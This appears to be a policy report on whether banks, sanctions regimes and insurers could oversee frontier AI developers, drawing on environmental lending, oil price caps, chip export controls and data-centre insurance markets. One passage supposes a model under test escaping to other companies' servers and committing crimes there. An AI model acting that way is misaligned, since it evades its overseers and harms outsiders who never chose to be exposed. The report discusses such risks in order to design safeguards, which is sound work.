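In March 2024 JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo disappeared from the list of Equator signatories. All four said that the Principles would continue to inform their work, according to Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) of Reuters. These are the four banks whose loans Amiram and colleagues studied, and at least three of them now finance data centres. They may well have kept their procedures, but they no longer have to undergo the independent review that full signatories must have at least every three years. BankTrack's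 *The Equator Principles* lists 126 signatories in June 2026, down from 138.

Groups with more ambitious climate goals have closed. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021, promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The largest US banks left within about a month, ending with JPMorgan in January 2025, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025). The alliance shut down in October 2025. Some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). The insurers' equivalent had already closed in April 2024. Munich Re left it in March 2023, citing antitrust risk, and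 many others followed after a letter from US state attorneys general.

The end of the banking alliance probably changed emissions very little. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used the European Central Bank's records of individual loans to compare members with other banks. Members did not cut lending to the industries they had promised to clean up, and the data rule out a reduction of more than 2.6% relative to other banks. Their borrowers were no more likely to set emissions targets. But the members' own environmental and social ratings improved substantially after they joined.

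Antitrust law is a serious problem for any AI standard among lenders. The Equator Principles are probably less exposed to it than the alliances were, because each bank decides alone and no rule requires it to refuse anyone. A pact to deny loans to a particular developer would look much more like a boycott. Some US states also have laws against environmental and social lending policies.

### Liability for contaminated land

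The law has given lenders a stronger reason to investigate pollution. A 1980 federal statute, usually called Superfund, can make the owner or operator of a contaminated site pay for its clean-up even if someone else polluted it. The statute exempted lenders that held property only as security and took no part in managing it, but courts disagreed about the exemption's scope. In 1986 a federal court held a Maryland bank liable after it foreclosed on a polluted property and kept it.

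*United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990) went further. Fleet had lent to a cloth-printing company in Georgia that went bankrupt and left behind asbestos and drums of chemicals. A federal appeals court said a lender could be liable without running the site if it was involved enough in the company's finances to be able to influence how the company handled hazardous waste.

Lenders responded by making site assessments routine. In a basic assessment, a consultant searches old maps and official records, inspects the property, and interviews people who know it. The consultant recommends soil tests if something looks suspicious. Assessments became routine partly because of lender liability and partly because buyers of land could avoid liability themselves only by showing that they had made proper inquiries.

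Suppose a bank lends $1 million against a factory site that would cost $3 million to clean up. If the bank can't be held liable for the cleanup, it can lose only the $1 million. If it forecloses and becomes liable, it can lose $4 million. If a $5,000 assessment would let the bank avoid the loss, the assessment is worth buying when the chance of that loss exceeds 0.5% without liability, or 0.125% with it. Bondholders in an AI developer lack this extra incentive because they can't lose more than they lent.

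The Fleet Factors rule also made it risky for lenders to supervise borrowers closely, because a lender that did so was more likely to look capable of influencing the borrower. In 1996 Congress narrowed the liability to lenders that actually take part in managing a site. Under the amended law, a lender can monitor the borrower, write environmental covenants and demand a clean-up without becoming liable. It can also foreclose, provided it tries to sell the property reasonably quickly.

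Environmental covenants remained common after the change. Amiram and colleagues examined contracts from 2001 to 2007 and found that 61.5% of them had at least one. Lenders still had their own reasons to care, since contamination lowers the value of collateral and a large clean-up bill can leave a borrower unable to repay.

### What carries over to AI

Much of the Equator procedure would transfer easily. Banks already sort projects by risk, hire independent consultants and examine what a tenant has promised. At the first screening, they could also ask whether the tenant will train or run frontier models at the site. If so, an AI evaluator could review the developer's safety practices, just as an environmental consultant reviews a Category A project. The complaints procedure could also be adapted to let a developer's employees report concerns to the evaluator.

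Lenders can detect environmental harm more easily than harm from an AI model. Contaminated soil stays on the site that secures the loan, and a laboratory can measure the lead in it. A model trained at one data centre campus can run at many others, so inspecting the campus reveals little about the danger. People living near a project also help environmental lenders, because they notice the noise or a dry well and can delay the project until it becomes a credit risk. The people a dangerous model might harm could live anywhere, and most would not know they were at risk until something went wrong.

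Environmental and AI risks also arise at different times. According to Arup, lenders have the most influence while engineers are still choosing the site and cooling system, and can do little more than monitor once the building opens. A data centre's environmental effects depend heavily on those early choices. But its AI risk depends mostly on models that the developer trains years later, so a single review before construction would miss most of it. Repeated checks, such as those tied to instalments for chips, suit AI better.

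AI also has no equivalent of the IFC, which tested its standards on its own loans before commercial banks copied them. The most detailed safety frameworks for frontier models come from the models' own developers.

Liability might motivate lenders more than reputation did. A statute could make those who finance a frontier developer share responsibility for a catastrophe unless they had obtained a proper outside evaluation. It would need to protect lenders that monitor, as the 1996 amendment does, or lenders would be safer not monitoring at all. Even then, the threat would work less well than it did for polluted land, because a bank can pay for most clean-ups, but an accident that caused $1 trillion of damage would exceed any lender's capital. Some lenders might leave the market, which would favour hyperscalers that can pay for their own data centres.

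## Why do banks and insurers enforce sanctions, and would the same method work for AI?

Banks and insurers enforce sanctions because a mistake can cost them far more than any one customer is worth, and because a published list makes most forbidden customers fairly easy to recognise. The same method could work for AI if someone else had already judged whether a developer met the required standard, for instance by certifying that it had completed its safety tests. It would work badly if banks had to decide for themselves whether a lawful company was careful enough.

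### From a list to a blocked payment

Economic sanctions are legal bans on dealing with particular people, companies or countries. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of names, with aliases, addresses and identification numbers. The ban also covers unlisted companies if listed people together own at least half, so banks buy ownership records too.

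Software checks the bank's customers and the parties to each payment against the list. When it finds a likely match, the bank holds the payment while an employee compares details such as a date of birth. Most alerts are false. If the match is real, the bank has to freeze the money or reject the payment, and report it to OFAC.

US law bans dealing with sanctioned parties, and OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a bank that did not know it was breaking the rules. In 2020, Deutsche Bank's New York subsidiary paid $425,600 over 61 payments bound for accounts at a sanctioned Russian bank. Its screening software missed them because it looked only for exact matches and nobody had entered that bank's identification code. The law does not require every bank to use screening software, but a bank that does not screen at all risks such a penalty on every payment.

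Criminal cases do require intent and carry much larger penalties. The best known is the 2014 case against the French bank BNP Paribas. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, the bank knowingly moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for sanctioned customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba between 2004 and 2012. It removed their names from payment messages and routed money through other banks to hide its origin. In August 2005 a senior compliance officer warned colleagues that the bank was getting around the US embargo on Sudan, but the payments continued for years.

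BNP agreed to pay $8.97 billion, slightly more than the value of the payments. If the bank had earned 1% in fees on them, the penalty would have been about a hundred times that income. Breaking the law would then stop being profitable once the chance of detection exceeded about 1%.

New York's Department of Financial Services also made BNP part with 13 employees, including its group chief operating officer, and barred the business lines most involved from clearing dollars through the bank's New York branch for one year. Dollar clearing is the settlement of dollar payments between banks, and most of it passes through the United States. A large bank can survive a fine, but an international bank that lost dollar clearing altogether could not serve many of its corporate customers.

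### Secondary sanctions

A foreign bank can avoid some of this danger by keeping forbidden payments out of the United States. Secondary sanctions are meant to prevent this by penalising foreigners even for dealings that involve no American party, currency or bank.

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order of this kind against foreign banks that helped supply Russia's military industry. The Treasury could freeze such a bank's US assets or restrict the accounts through which it made dollar payments, even where there was no link to the United States, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity. The order covered banks that had acted "knowingly or unknowingly", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024).

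Within weeks, several banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates delayed payments from Russia, closed accounts or demanded proof of what the goods were for. China's exports to Russia fell by about 16% in March 2024 from a year earlier, their first annual fall since mid-2022. Other causes may have contributed, but the timing is consistent with payment problems playing a part, and Russian officials acknowledged those problems. Traders later found smaller banks and middlemen to work with.

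The threat depended on Washington's willingness to carry it out. Rudnik and Wiśniewska (2026) write in *The EU's twenty-first sanctions package against Russia* that the Trump administration's suspension of secondary sanctions let Russia open new payment channels and reduce its transaction costs. In October 2026, President Trump also waived penalties for buying Russian oil and gas, days before they were due to take effect under a law he had signed the previous month (Singh and Ward, 2026, *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect*). If an AI rule relied on the same threat, a president could presumably waive its penalties to help a favoured developer.

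### The price cap on Russian oil

Governments relied on insurers to enforce the price cap on Russian oil. From 5 December 2022, the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia barred their companies from shipping, financing or insuring Russian crude sold for more than $60 a barrel. They wanted to reduce Russia's earnings from the oil but keep it flowing so that world prices would not jump.

The plan depended on protection and indemnity insurance, which pays for oil spills, wrecks and injured crew. International rules require large tankers to prove they have cover for spills, and a port can turn away a ship without it. Twelve mutual insurers, most of them in Europe, covered about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Judged by how much customers need the service and how few firms provide it, ship liability insurance was about as good a chokepoint as finance offers.

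An insurer does not normally know what a cargo cost, so the rules relied on attestations, which are signed statements that the price was within the cap. The trader, who knew the price, kept the invoices and gave a statement to the shipowner, who gave one to the insurer. An insurer that kept these statements and had no reason to doubt them was safe from penalties even if one was false. From December 2023 the coalition asked for a new statement for each cargo.

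The arrangement protected honest insurers but gave them little reason to investigate. Sweden and Finland later pushed for a complete ban on services for Russian tankers, partly because of falsified documents and partly because a simple ban would be easier for European firms to follow, according to *EU agrees fresh sanctions on Russia* (Liboreiro, 2026).

The cap seemed to work at first, but the discount on Russian oil narrowed within months. In January 2023, Urals, Russia's main export blend, sold for about $49 a barrel, while Brent, the international benchmark, averaged about $82. By September Urals had risen to about $83, and the gap had shrunk from $33 to about $11. The cap probably caused only part of the early gap, because the EU stopped importing most Russian seaborne crude on the day the cap began, which forced Russia to offer discounts to buyers farther away.

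Meanwhile, Russia and its trading partners assembled a "shadow fleet" of old tankers that operated without Western insurance. KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) counts 184 of them among the 285 tankers that carried Russian oil in October 2026, and these 184 moved about two-thirds of the oil. About 93% of them were more than 15 years old, which makes a spill more likely, and 42% had Russian insurance.

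Governments have sanctioned hundreds of these ships. The EU alone had listed 673 by July, including 41 it had just added, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). But sanctions matter much less to a ship that no longer uses Western services. Of the 78 shadow tankers with Russian insurance in October, 70 were already under sanctions. Ships can also change flags easily. KSE Institute found that 41 tankers had carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea since December 2025, and 12 of them had already moved to another flag.

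Western companies still have some influence. Wickenden (2026) reports in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* that tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries carried 37% of Russia's seaborne oil that month. Russia nevertheless earned €352 million a day from seaborne crude, the most since at least January 2022. Wickenden estimates that a $30 cap, with lower caps on oil products, would have cut that month's seaborne oil revenue by 25%, or €3.4 billion. But the estimate assumes full enforcement, and Russia uses the shadow fleet to evade the cap.

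The cap's effect on revenue is hard to separate from changes in the world oil price. An unnamed European source told Agence Europe that the cap had reduced Russia's revenue by 30% in 2025 and by another 10% in early 2026. These figures are an official's claim, not findings from a study. After the Strait of Hormuz closed, Russia's monthly oil revenue almost doubled, from $9.7 billion in February 2026 to $19 billion in March, according to International Energy Agency figures that Liboreiro cites.

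The EU has since lowered its cap to $44.10 and frozen it there until July 2027. In April 2026 member states approved a complete ban on insurance and other services for ships carrying Russian crude, but postponed it until the G7 agrees because Greece and Malta feared losing business to China and India. Euronews' *How the EU's maritime services ban ended in limbo* (2026) described the ban as still stalled in August.

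Governments have now turned their attention to the replacement insurers. In November the EU imposed sanctions on insurers and managers that serve the shadow fleet (Schuler, *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*, 2026). The Commission also proposed a ban on tankers insured in Russia, though it has not defined what counts as insured in Russia (FleetLeaks, *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers*, 2026). On 4 December some 40 countries met in Paris to discuss, among other things, penalties for those who insure ships carrying fuel to Russia (MarineLink, *Ukraine Allies Weigh Sanctions on Oil Shipments to Russia*, 2026).

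The cap resembles AI oversight more closely than a list of names does, because the insurer had to rely on someone else's statement about a fact it could not see. A lender that accepted a safety certificate written by the developer would have the same problem as an insurer relying on a trader's attestation. An independent evaluator would be more trustworthy, but only if the lender had to stop paying out when it had reason to doubt the certificate.

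### The cost to lawful customers

Heavy penalties also make banks refuse customers who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a small charity working in Syria earns a bank $5,000 a year, and the bank sees a one-in-10,000 chance each year that the charity's payments will lead to a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $10,000 a year, so the bank is better off closing the account. A closer check might show that the charity is safe, but it could easily cost more than $5,000.

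This overcompliance, which bankers call "de-risking", can cut off whole classes of customers at once. In 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled a large share of the money that Somalis in the United States sent home, closed the accounts of the companies that transferred it. The Charity & Security Network, an association of non-profits, reported in 2017 that about two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with their banks. Banks also cut the number of active accounts they held for foreign banks by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Sanctions were only one cause of all this, along with money-laundering rules and thin profits.

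Banks might respond to heavy AI penalties in the same way. A start-up or university laboratory whose models pose little danger could lose its bank because checking it would cost the bank more than its account earns. A hyperscaler would bring in enough business to justify the cost of checking, and could pay for much of its computing from its own cash anyway.

### Chips and the banks that finance them

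US export controls on advanced chips are the nearest thing to sanctions in AI finance. A company needs a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. The controls still apply after a chip's first sale, so a later owner who ships it onward without a licence can also break them.

*Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) explains what the US Commerce Department expects of banks under its export rules. General Prohibition 10 bars banks in any country from financing or servicing a controlled item when they know that somebody has broken the export rules with it or is about to. A bank counts as knowing if it is aware that a violation is highly probable, and it may count as knowing if it deliberately avoids the facts. A bank that misses an export violation in good faith has not broken this rule, whereas one that misses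 a US sanctions violation in good faith could still face a civil penalty.

The Bureau recommends a routine that a bank can follow without understanding chips:

- Before accepting a customer, and regularly afterwards, compare it with the Bureau's lists of restricted companies. Where appropriate, check the customer's own customers too.
- If a listed customer trades in controlled goods, ask it to certify that it has proper controls.
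- Review payments afterwards for warning signs, such as a customer who will not name the final user or a last-minute change in the payment's route.
- If a serious warning sign has no good explanation, stop doing business with the parties involved.

The Bureau does not generally expect banks to check names while a payment is in progress, because exporters usually know more about the goods. The exception is payments likely to involve exports, which it expects banks to check against a shorter list of high-risk names.

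Sometimes the government supplies the knowledge a bank lacks. After a bank reports something suspicious, the Bureau may give it information showing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The bank must then stop financing the goods and may have to drop the customer. A similar arrangement would suit AI, because officials with technical staff would make the difficult judgment and the bank would only have to act on it.

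The guidance created no new regulation, but the law firm Davis Polk's *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* describes it as a significant expansion of banks' duties. Most financial institutions had only basic export-control procedures at the time, according to Winston & Strawn's *BIS Releases Six-Page Guidance Statement to Financial Institutions Regarding Best Practices* (2024). Some then began to demand details of customers' exports, according to *BIS Guidance* by MassPoint, another law firm. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests banks will change their procedures if they fear a regulator could later accuse them of ignoring a warning.

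In May 2025 the Bureau applied the same prohibition to some of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, warning that a company in any country could break the law by buying, using or financing them without a licence. Most public enforcement over chips has concerned exporters and smugglers, so banks have little idea what a failure to check would cost them. The Megaspeed case showed that even large lenders can overlook their customers' own customers.

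Export controls are still much easier to check than AI safety. A chip is a physical object with a serial number, and it either has a licence to cross a border or doesn't. The rules mostly don't cover what a lawful owner does with it. One exception bars Americans, including American banks, from supporting activities they know to involve certain weapons or military-intelligence programmes. That exception could apply to a bank that knowingly financed a model for such a programme, but it would not apply just because a bank's customer was careless with a powerful model.

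### Identity and conduct

A bank screens for sanctions by identifying its customers and checking them against a list. It already knows who the frontier AI developers are, because only a few companies build the most capable models and all of them are well known. The bank would need to find out how those companies behave, which it couldn't learn from a list.

There is also no agreed measure of safe behaviour. In 2026, METR and Anthropic disagreed about how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, even though both had inside access, so a credit officer could hardly be expected to settle such a question. Safety is a matter of degree too, since a developer can test its models a little or a lot, whereas a payment to a sanctioned bank is illegal whatever its size.

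These differences affect what kind of liability makes sense. Penalties without proof of intent improve name screening, because a bank can respond by buying better software and ownership data. If a bank faced similar penalties whenever a borrower's model caused harm, it would have no comparable tool and would probably refuse the riskier-looking developers and charge the rest more. A penalty for paying out without a valid certificate would be fairer, since any bank could avoid it.

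### Conditions with a yes-or-no answer

Some safety conditions could fit this method, provided that somebody other than the bank answered the technical part.

| Question for the bank | Who supplies the answer | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Has an approved evaluator signed a certificate in the last 90 days? | The evaluator | Whether the tests were good enough |
| Has the developer filed the safety reports the law requires? | The state that receives them | Whether the reports are accurate |
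| Are the developer's models free of government restrictions? | The agency that issues the orders | Dangers that officials have not found |
| Are the chips at the address in the loan contract? | An inspector with a list of serial numbers | What the chips are doing |

The certificate is the most useful, since only the evaluator examines the models. The bank would check the signature and the date, much as insurers checked for an attestation under the oil price cap. The chips' location is easier to verify, but checking it would mainly help against smuggling.

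A bank can only partly check whether a developer reports incidents promptly. Once an incident comes to light, the bank can compare its date with the date of the report, but if a developer has reported nothing, the bank cannot tell whether the developer had no incidents or hid them. A bank also cannot check a condition that a model must be "safe" or have "no dangerous abilities" unless an evaluator first turns it into a specific test with a pass mark.

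A government could make the check even simpler by publishing a list of developers that had failed a legal duty. The New York department that suspended BNP's dollar clearing would be well placed to do this because it will also house the RAISE Act's oversight office. But the Act does not require banks to refuse to serve a developer that breaks it, and other laws limit how far supervisors can press banks to drop a lawful customer. A developer listed by mistake could lose its financing within days, so it would need a much faster appeal than people on sanctions lists usually get.

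## What AI risks do insurers cover and refuse today?

Insurers compete to cover the buildings and chips used for AI, but some are withdrawing cover for claims over what AI models do. These are separate markets. Property insurance, which lenders usually require, pays if a fire destroys a data centre. Liability insurance covers a developer if someone sues over harm its model caused, and frontier developers carry far less of it than they would need after a serious accident.

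### Insuring the building

The largest data-centre projects are now too big for insurers to cover in full. Builders' risk insurance, which pays for damage during construction, used to match a project's full replacement cost. In ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured*, Sedat Kunt of the insurance broker Marsh said a large data-centre project was worth $1 billion to $2.5 billion two years ago and is worth $5 billion to $25 billion now. Insurers therefore set the limit by probable maximum loss, an engineer's estimate of the most that one fire or tornado is likely to destroy. For a $10 billion project, Kunt starts with $2.5 billion of cover. He knew of only three insurance placements anywhere above $5 billion.

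Owners also want cover for the income they would lose if an insured accident delayed the opening. On a large campus, the lost rent can come close to the cost of construction, so this cover uses up much of what insurers are willing to risk. Without the cover for lost income, Kunt could arrange $8 billion or $9 billion of insurance.

No single insurer takes a large share of the risk on a large data centre. Munich Re offers about $250 million for one construction project, so $10 billion of cover takes 40 or more companies, according to *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* (Snape, 2026). Brokers now recruit groups of insurers in advance. Marsh opened a construction facility called Nimbus in June 2025 and raised its limit to $2.7 billion in January (*Marsh Risk Expands Nimbus Facility for Major Data Center Projects*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Aon's programme, which covers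 both construction and operation, grew from $3.5 billion in April to $5 billion in July (*Aon expands data center insurance program to $5bn amid capacity crunch*, Rosanes, 2026). In August, Marsh launched Stratus, which offers up to $10 billion for data centres already in operation (Marsh, 2026). Its 30 capital providers decide separately whether to support each site, so an owner may get less than the full amount.

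Patricia Kwan, an analyst at S&P, told ENR that insurance on the biggest data-centre campuses still covers "only a third, maybe at best half" of their value. The broker Willis, however, has complained that some data centres carry too much insurance (Rosanes, 2026, *Over-insured data centers are a growing problem, Willis says*). Both claims can be true, because a policy for half a campus's value may still exceed the damage from any likely accident.

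No hyperscale campus has yet had a major loss, so nobody knows how the insurance market would react to one. Swiss Re estimates that natural catastrophes could do nearly $10 billion of damage at a single site. Kunt thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $2 billion to $2.5 billion but would look more closely at prices and terms afterwards.

### What lenders do about the gap

Some lenders ask for insurance at full replacement value in their standard terms. This already causes clashes on projects worth $4 billion to $6 billion, according to Jason Romero, chief operating officer of Stealth AI, in ENR's *Close the Gaps in Data Center Project Insurance Policies, Say Risk Managers*. If the cover falls short, a lender can walk away or accept the gap. Blackstone and KKR turned down some AI debt because the cover was incomplete, according to EnterpriseAM's *Insuring the boom*, which summarises a Financial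 Times report. But Meta's $30 billion campus in Louisiana has only about $4 billion of cover, and investors who want a share of such popular deals have to accept the shortfall.

Partial cover may be enough for a lender. Suppose lenders have lent $7 billion against a $10 billion campus insured for $2.5 billion. If a tornado destroys $4 billion of it, the surviving $6 billion and the insurance payment together still exceed the debt. Ignoring lost rent, the lenders' security would fall below the debt only if the damage passed $5.5 billion.

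Hyperscalers can bear the rest of the risk themselves. In *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*, S&P Global Ratings expects them to keep covering much of it through captive insurers, which they own. A smaller sponsor has fewer resources to absorb losses, and Snape reports that the uninsured risk affects the rating of the project's debt.

Lenders can also buy credit insurance, which pays them if the borrower defaults. Insurers that sell it are starting to reach the limit of what they can take on, according to *AI data centres put insurers' capacity and credit risk under stress test* (Recamara, 2026). Credit insurance is more relevant to AI safety than property insurance. If a government took a developer's models off the market and the developer stopped paying rent, a credit insurer might have to pay, depending on the policy's terms. A property insurer would probably owe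 nothing, because most property policies cover only physical damage. Even an outage rarely triggers them, according to *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (Wood, 2026).

### Insuring what the models do

A developer facing a claim over its model might turn to any of four common policies:

- Commercial general liability covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and invasion of privacy.
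- Technology errors and omissions cover pays when a product or service fails and a customer loses money.
- Cyber insurance covers break-ins and stolen data.
- Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's leaders, such as a shareholder lawsuit over misleading statements about AI.

Many insurance policies do not mention AI, so they may cover it by default. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes how insurers are ending this "silent" cover in different ways in each line of business. Cyber insurers mostly still pay for losses from familiar crimes committed with the help of AI. Some technology insurers refuse claims over what a model produces, while others add explicit cover for a short list of risks. Insurers say they cannot see inside AI systems or predict the losses, and they worry about very large-scale harm.

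The most widely discussed exclusions come from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for much of the industry. In January 2026, it released three clauses for liability policies.

| Clause | Cover it applies to | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
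| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Products and completed operations insurance covers harm that a company's goods or work cause after delivery. All three clauses exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. The law firm Lathrop GPM says the definition of generative AI includes any system that has learned from data and can create content such as text, images or code.

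If a chatbot tells a user to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure the user, CG 40 47 would exclude the claim from the developer's general liability policy, but CG 40 48 would not. Both clauses would exclude a defamation claim if the chatbot falsely accused a real person of a crime.

The clauses are optional, and nobody has published a count of the insurers using them. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. A lawyer in the same article had seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. The broker Gallagher says they have started to appear in general liability policies, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. Some insurers may prefer to cover AI risks and charge more, because most businesses use AI and a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell.

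Some insurers have written much broader exclusions of their own. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for directors' and professional liability policies, removes cover for claims over any use or development of AI. A retailer would lose cover for part of its business, but a frontier developer would lose it for nearly all of its business, because it does little except develop AI. The clause also excludes claims over a policyholder's own AI policies and procedures, so a directors' liability insurer that adopts it has little financial reason to ask whether a developer's safety oversight works.

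### What frontier developers carry

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged with help from Aon, though another source told the paper the figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025).

*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, it disclosed that its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that it has given some indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit. The cost of its directors and officers (D&O) insurance is also rising. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*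 (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident.

These gaps have not stopped either company from operating. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1.5 billion in about eight days, so it could absorb another settlement of that size. It could not absorb the cost of a catastrophe, but the available insurance would barely help, since even $300 million would pay only 0.03% of the damage from a $1 trillion accident.

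### Specialist policies and AIUC-1

A few companies sell insurance written specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has covered the failure of AI systems to perform as promised. Armilla, a Canadian company that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, has advertised AI liability cover of up to $25 million. Fenwick describes explicit AI cover as at an early stage and not yet widely adopted.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, links its insurance to a standard called AIUC-1. The standard is for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. It has six parts: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. To get a certificate, a company submits its agent to an independent audit and to tests in which specialists try to make it leak data or misbehave. The results help an insurer decide whether to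 cover the agent and at what price.

AIUC-1 shows that an insurer can turn a vague demand for safety into tests that an outsider can run. Its section on society includes safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons misuse. But the standard mainly suits businesses that deploy agents, for whom a typical loss might be a wrongly promised refund or a leaked customer file. Certifying a customer-service agent reveals little about what the underlying model could do without its safeguards, and nothing about models that the developer has not released. The sums are also small for a frontier developer, since a $25 million policy would have paid one-sixtieth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

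### How the two markets fare on the five tests

| Test | Property insurance | Liability insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Strong for projects that borrow, though partial cover often suffices | Weak, because developers operate without full cover |
| Concentration | Dozens of insurers share a large site | Few insurers want frontier developers' risks |
| Sight | The building and its equipment | The models, if the insurer pays for expert testing |
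| Motive | Fire, storms and breakdown | Harm from models, up to the policy limit and unless excluded |
| Authority | Insurers set terms by contract, under state supervision | The same |

Insurers investigate the risks they might have to pay for, so the cover that data centre construction most depends on involves the fewest questions about AI models. FM Global, a property insurer, is known for strict requirements on building design, and better buildings lead to fewer claims. It would save no money by checking whether a developer had tested its model's ability to help people build biological weapons, because an attack elsewhere would not damage the data centre. If one of 40 insurers on a project insisted on such a check anyway, the broker would need to replace only about 2.5% of the cover.

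Property insurers have some reason to care about physical security, because guards and access controls protect both the building and the model files inside it. They have less reason to care about hackers because, according to Law360 (2026), many of their policies contain broad exclusions for cyberattacks.

Brokers are more concentrated than insurers. Marsh, Aon and Willis each run large data-centre programmes, and a borrower would find it hard to avoid a rule that all three applied. But a broker earns money by placing insurance and does not pay the claims, so it has even less reason than an insurer to turn a project away.

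Credit insurers come closest to being both needed and motivated to oversee a developer, because lenders want their cover and the insurers could lose money if the developer were shut down. But they are no better able than lenders to judge a model, and would need the same independent evaluator.

A lender could try to connect the two markets by refusing to lend against the building unless the developer carries liability insurance. It would have some reason to, because a large court judgment against the developer could interrupt the rent. But insurers do not sell enough of this cover. Lenders already accept partial property insurance on the collateral itself, so they would probably waive a liability requirement rather than lose the deal.

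## Would compulsory insurance make frontier developers safer?

Compulsory insurance would make frontier developers safer only if insurers reduced the risk of harm by more than the cover increased it. Cover increases risk through moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers can offset this by inspecting customers, charging careless ones more, refusing to cover them or paying for safety research. They have done so in some industries where they could see the danger and set each customer's premium separately. Cyber insurance, which resembles AI insurance most closely, has a weaker record of reducing risk.

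### When insurance can reduce harm

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper by Cristian Trout, starts with how much care a company would take if only lawsuits, customers and self-interest restrained it. If that is already the right amount, insurance can only make things worse. Insurance can help if something makes the company too careless and insurers are well placed to correct that. Suppose a developer, once insured, drops tests that would have prevented $100 million of harm a year. The public gains only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than those tests would have.

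Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard. The company would probably gain business if governments required AI insurance. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) discloses the job and says the research was finished before the job began and was not funded by the company.

Trout gives several reasons to think frontier developers take too little care:

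- A developer can't lose more than it owns, so damage above that amount costs it nothing.
- Developers are racing for market share, which makes delay expensive.
- Competitors can copy safety research, so the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit.
- An accident like Three Mile Island could turn the public against the whole industry, but each developer would prefer that the others paid to prevent it.
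- Young companies tend to be overconfident and to neglect rare disasters.

These problems are worst for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. If a coding assistant keeps breaking its customers' software, they will switch, so the developer has a reason to fix it even without insurance. But if a model under test escapes to other companies' servers and commits crimes there, the victims may never have been customers who could switch.

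Insurers also treat large risks differently from small ones. In a new market, they often sell small policies cheaply and use the claims to work out what to charge. A catastrophic loss would be too expensive to learn from in this way, so they either refuse to cover the risk or study it first. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

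### The record in other industries

Steam boilers are the classic example of safety inspection by insurers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. If they found a corroded plate before it burst, the company avoided paying for an explosion. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, but better steel, state inspection laws and a national engineering code arrived in the same period. This history shows that insurers can run a serious inspection system, but it is unclear how many explosions the inspections prevented.

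Trout credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers with helping to halve workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after US states had made employers liable for injuries. Machinery and working practices were also changing, so here too the effect of insurance is hard to isolate.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a rare catastrophe. Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers had no accident record on which to base prices. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance, directed claims to them and committed the government to covering the largest losses. Insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants. Plants that score badly pay a surcharge on their premiums, and the scores correlate with the federal nuclear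 regulator's findings.

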